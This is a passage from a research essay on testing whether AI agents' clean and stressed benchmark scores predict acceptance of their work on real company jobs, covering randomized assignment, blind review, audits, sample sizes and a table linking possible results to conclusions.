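Even a careful experiment tests agents under stresses that researchers chose. To find out whether scores under those stresses are useful outside the experiment, a company could try the agents on real jobs. Managers would first write their requests and list the jobs they were willing to delegate. A computer would then assign each job to an agent at random, so that managers couldn't save the easy jobs for one agent. Each manager would judge the results without knowing which agent had done the work.

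The company should record whether the person who assigned the job accepts the result, how long they spend on repairs and what damage the company finds later. People miss many errors in work they accept, so someone else should audit a random sample of accepted jobs. Agents working on the same customer table could spoil each other's results, so each should have its own set of customers. A person would have to approve irreversible actions, and any request they refused would count as a near miss.

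If managers accept 20% of the older agent's jobs and 35% of the newer one's, testing each agent on about 135 jobs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That 15-point gain would be close to the example's 16-point gain under stress and far below its clean gain of 40 points.

One such match could be luck, because researchers can raise or lower the stressed score by making the instructions more or less vague. A fair test needs more agents and several kinds of work. Researchers would measure how each score relates to acceptance on some kinds of work, then use those relationships to predict acceptance on the others and see which score gives more accurate predictions.

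The experiments also need carefully chosen agents. In SWE-Shift, the clean and shifted scores were so closely correlated that they would usually predict the same winner. The most informative agents are those whose ranking depends on which score is used, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash in AM-Bench.

| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| Clean success rises and stressed success doesn't | The benchmark gain doesn't carry over to that condition |
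| Stressed success rises, but *D* is negative | The gain partly survives, and the benchmark overstates it |
| *D* is zero or positive, with clean success well below 100% | The gain fully survives, in points |
| Stressed success rises only when the agent can ask | The newer model asks better questions or makes better use of the answers |
| Stressed success rises equally when it can't ask | The newer model is better at guessing or searching |
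| The undisturbed continuations disagree as often as the disturbed and undisturbed ones | Chance could explain the successes that seem lost to the change |
| No severe errors occur in 300 independent runs | The rate is probably under 1% in jobs like these, but 0.5% remains possible |
| The gain appears with simulated users and not with people | The newer model is better at handling simulated users |
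| The stressed score predicts acceptance on new kinds of work better than the clean score | Managers should choose agents by the stressed score |
| The clean score predicts acceptance equally well | The stress test adds little for choosing an agent, or it tests the wrong kind of stress |
| Acceptance rises, and so do the errors found in audits | The newer agent's mistakes are harder to notice |
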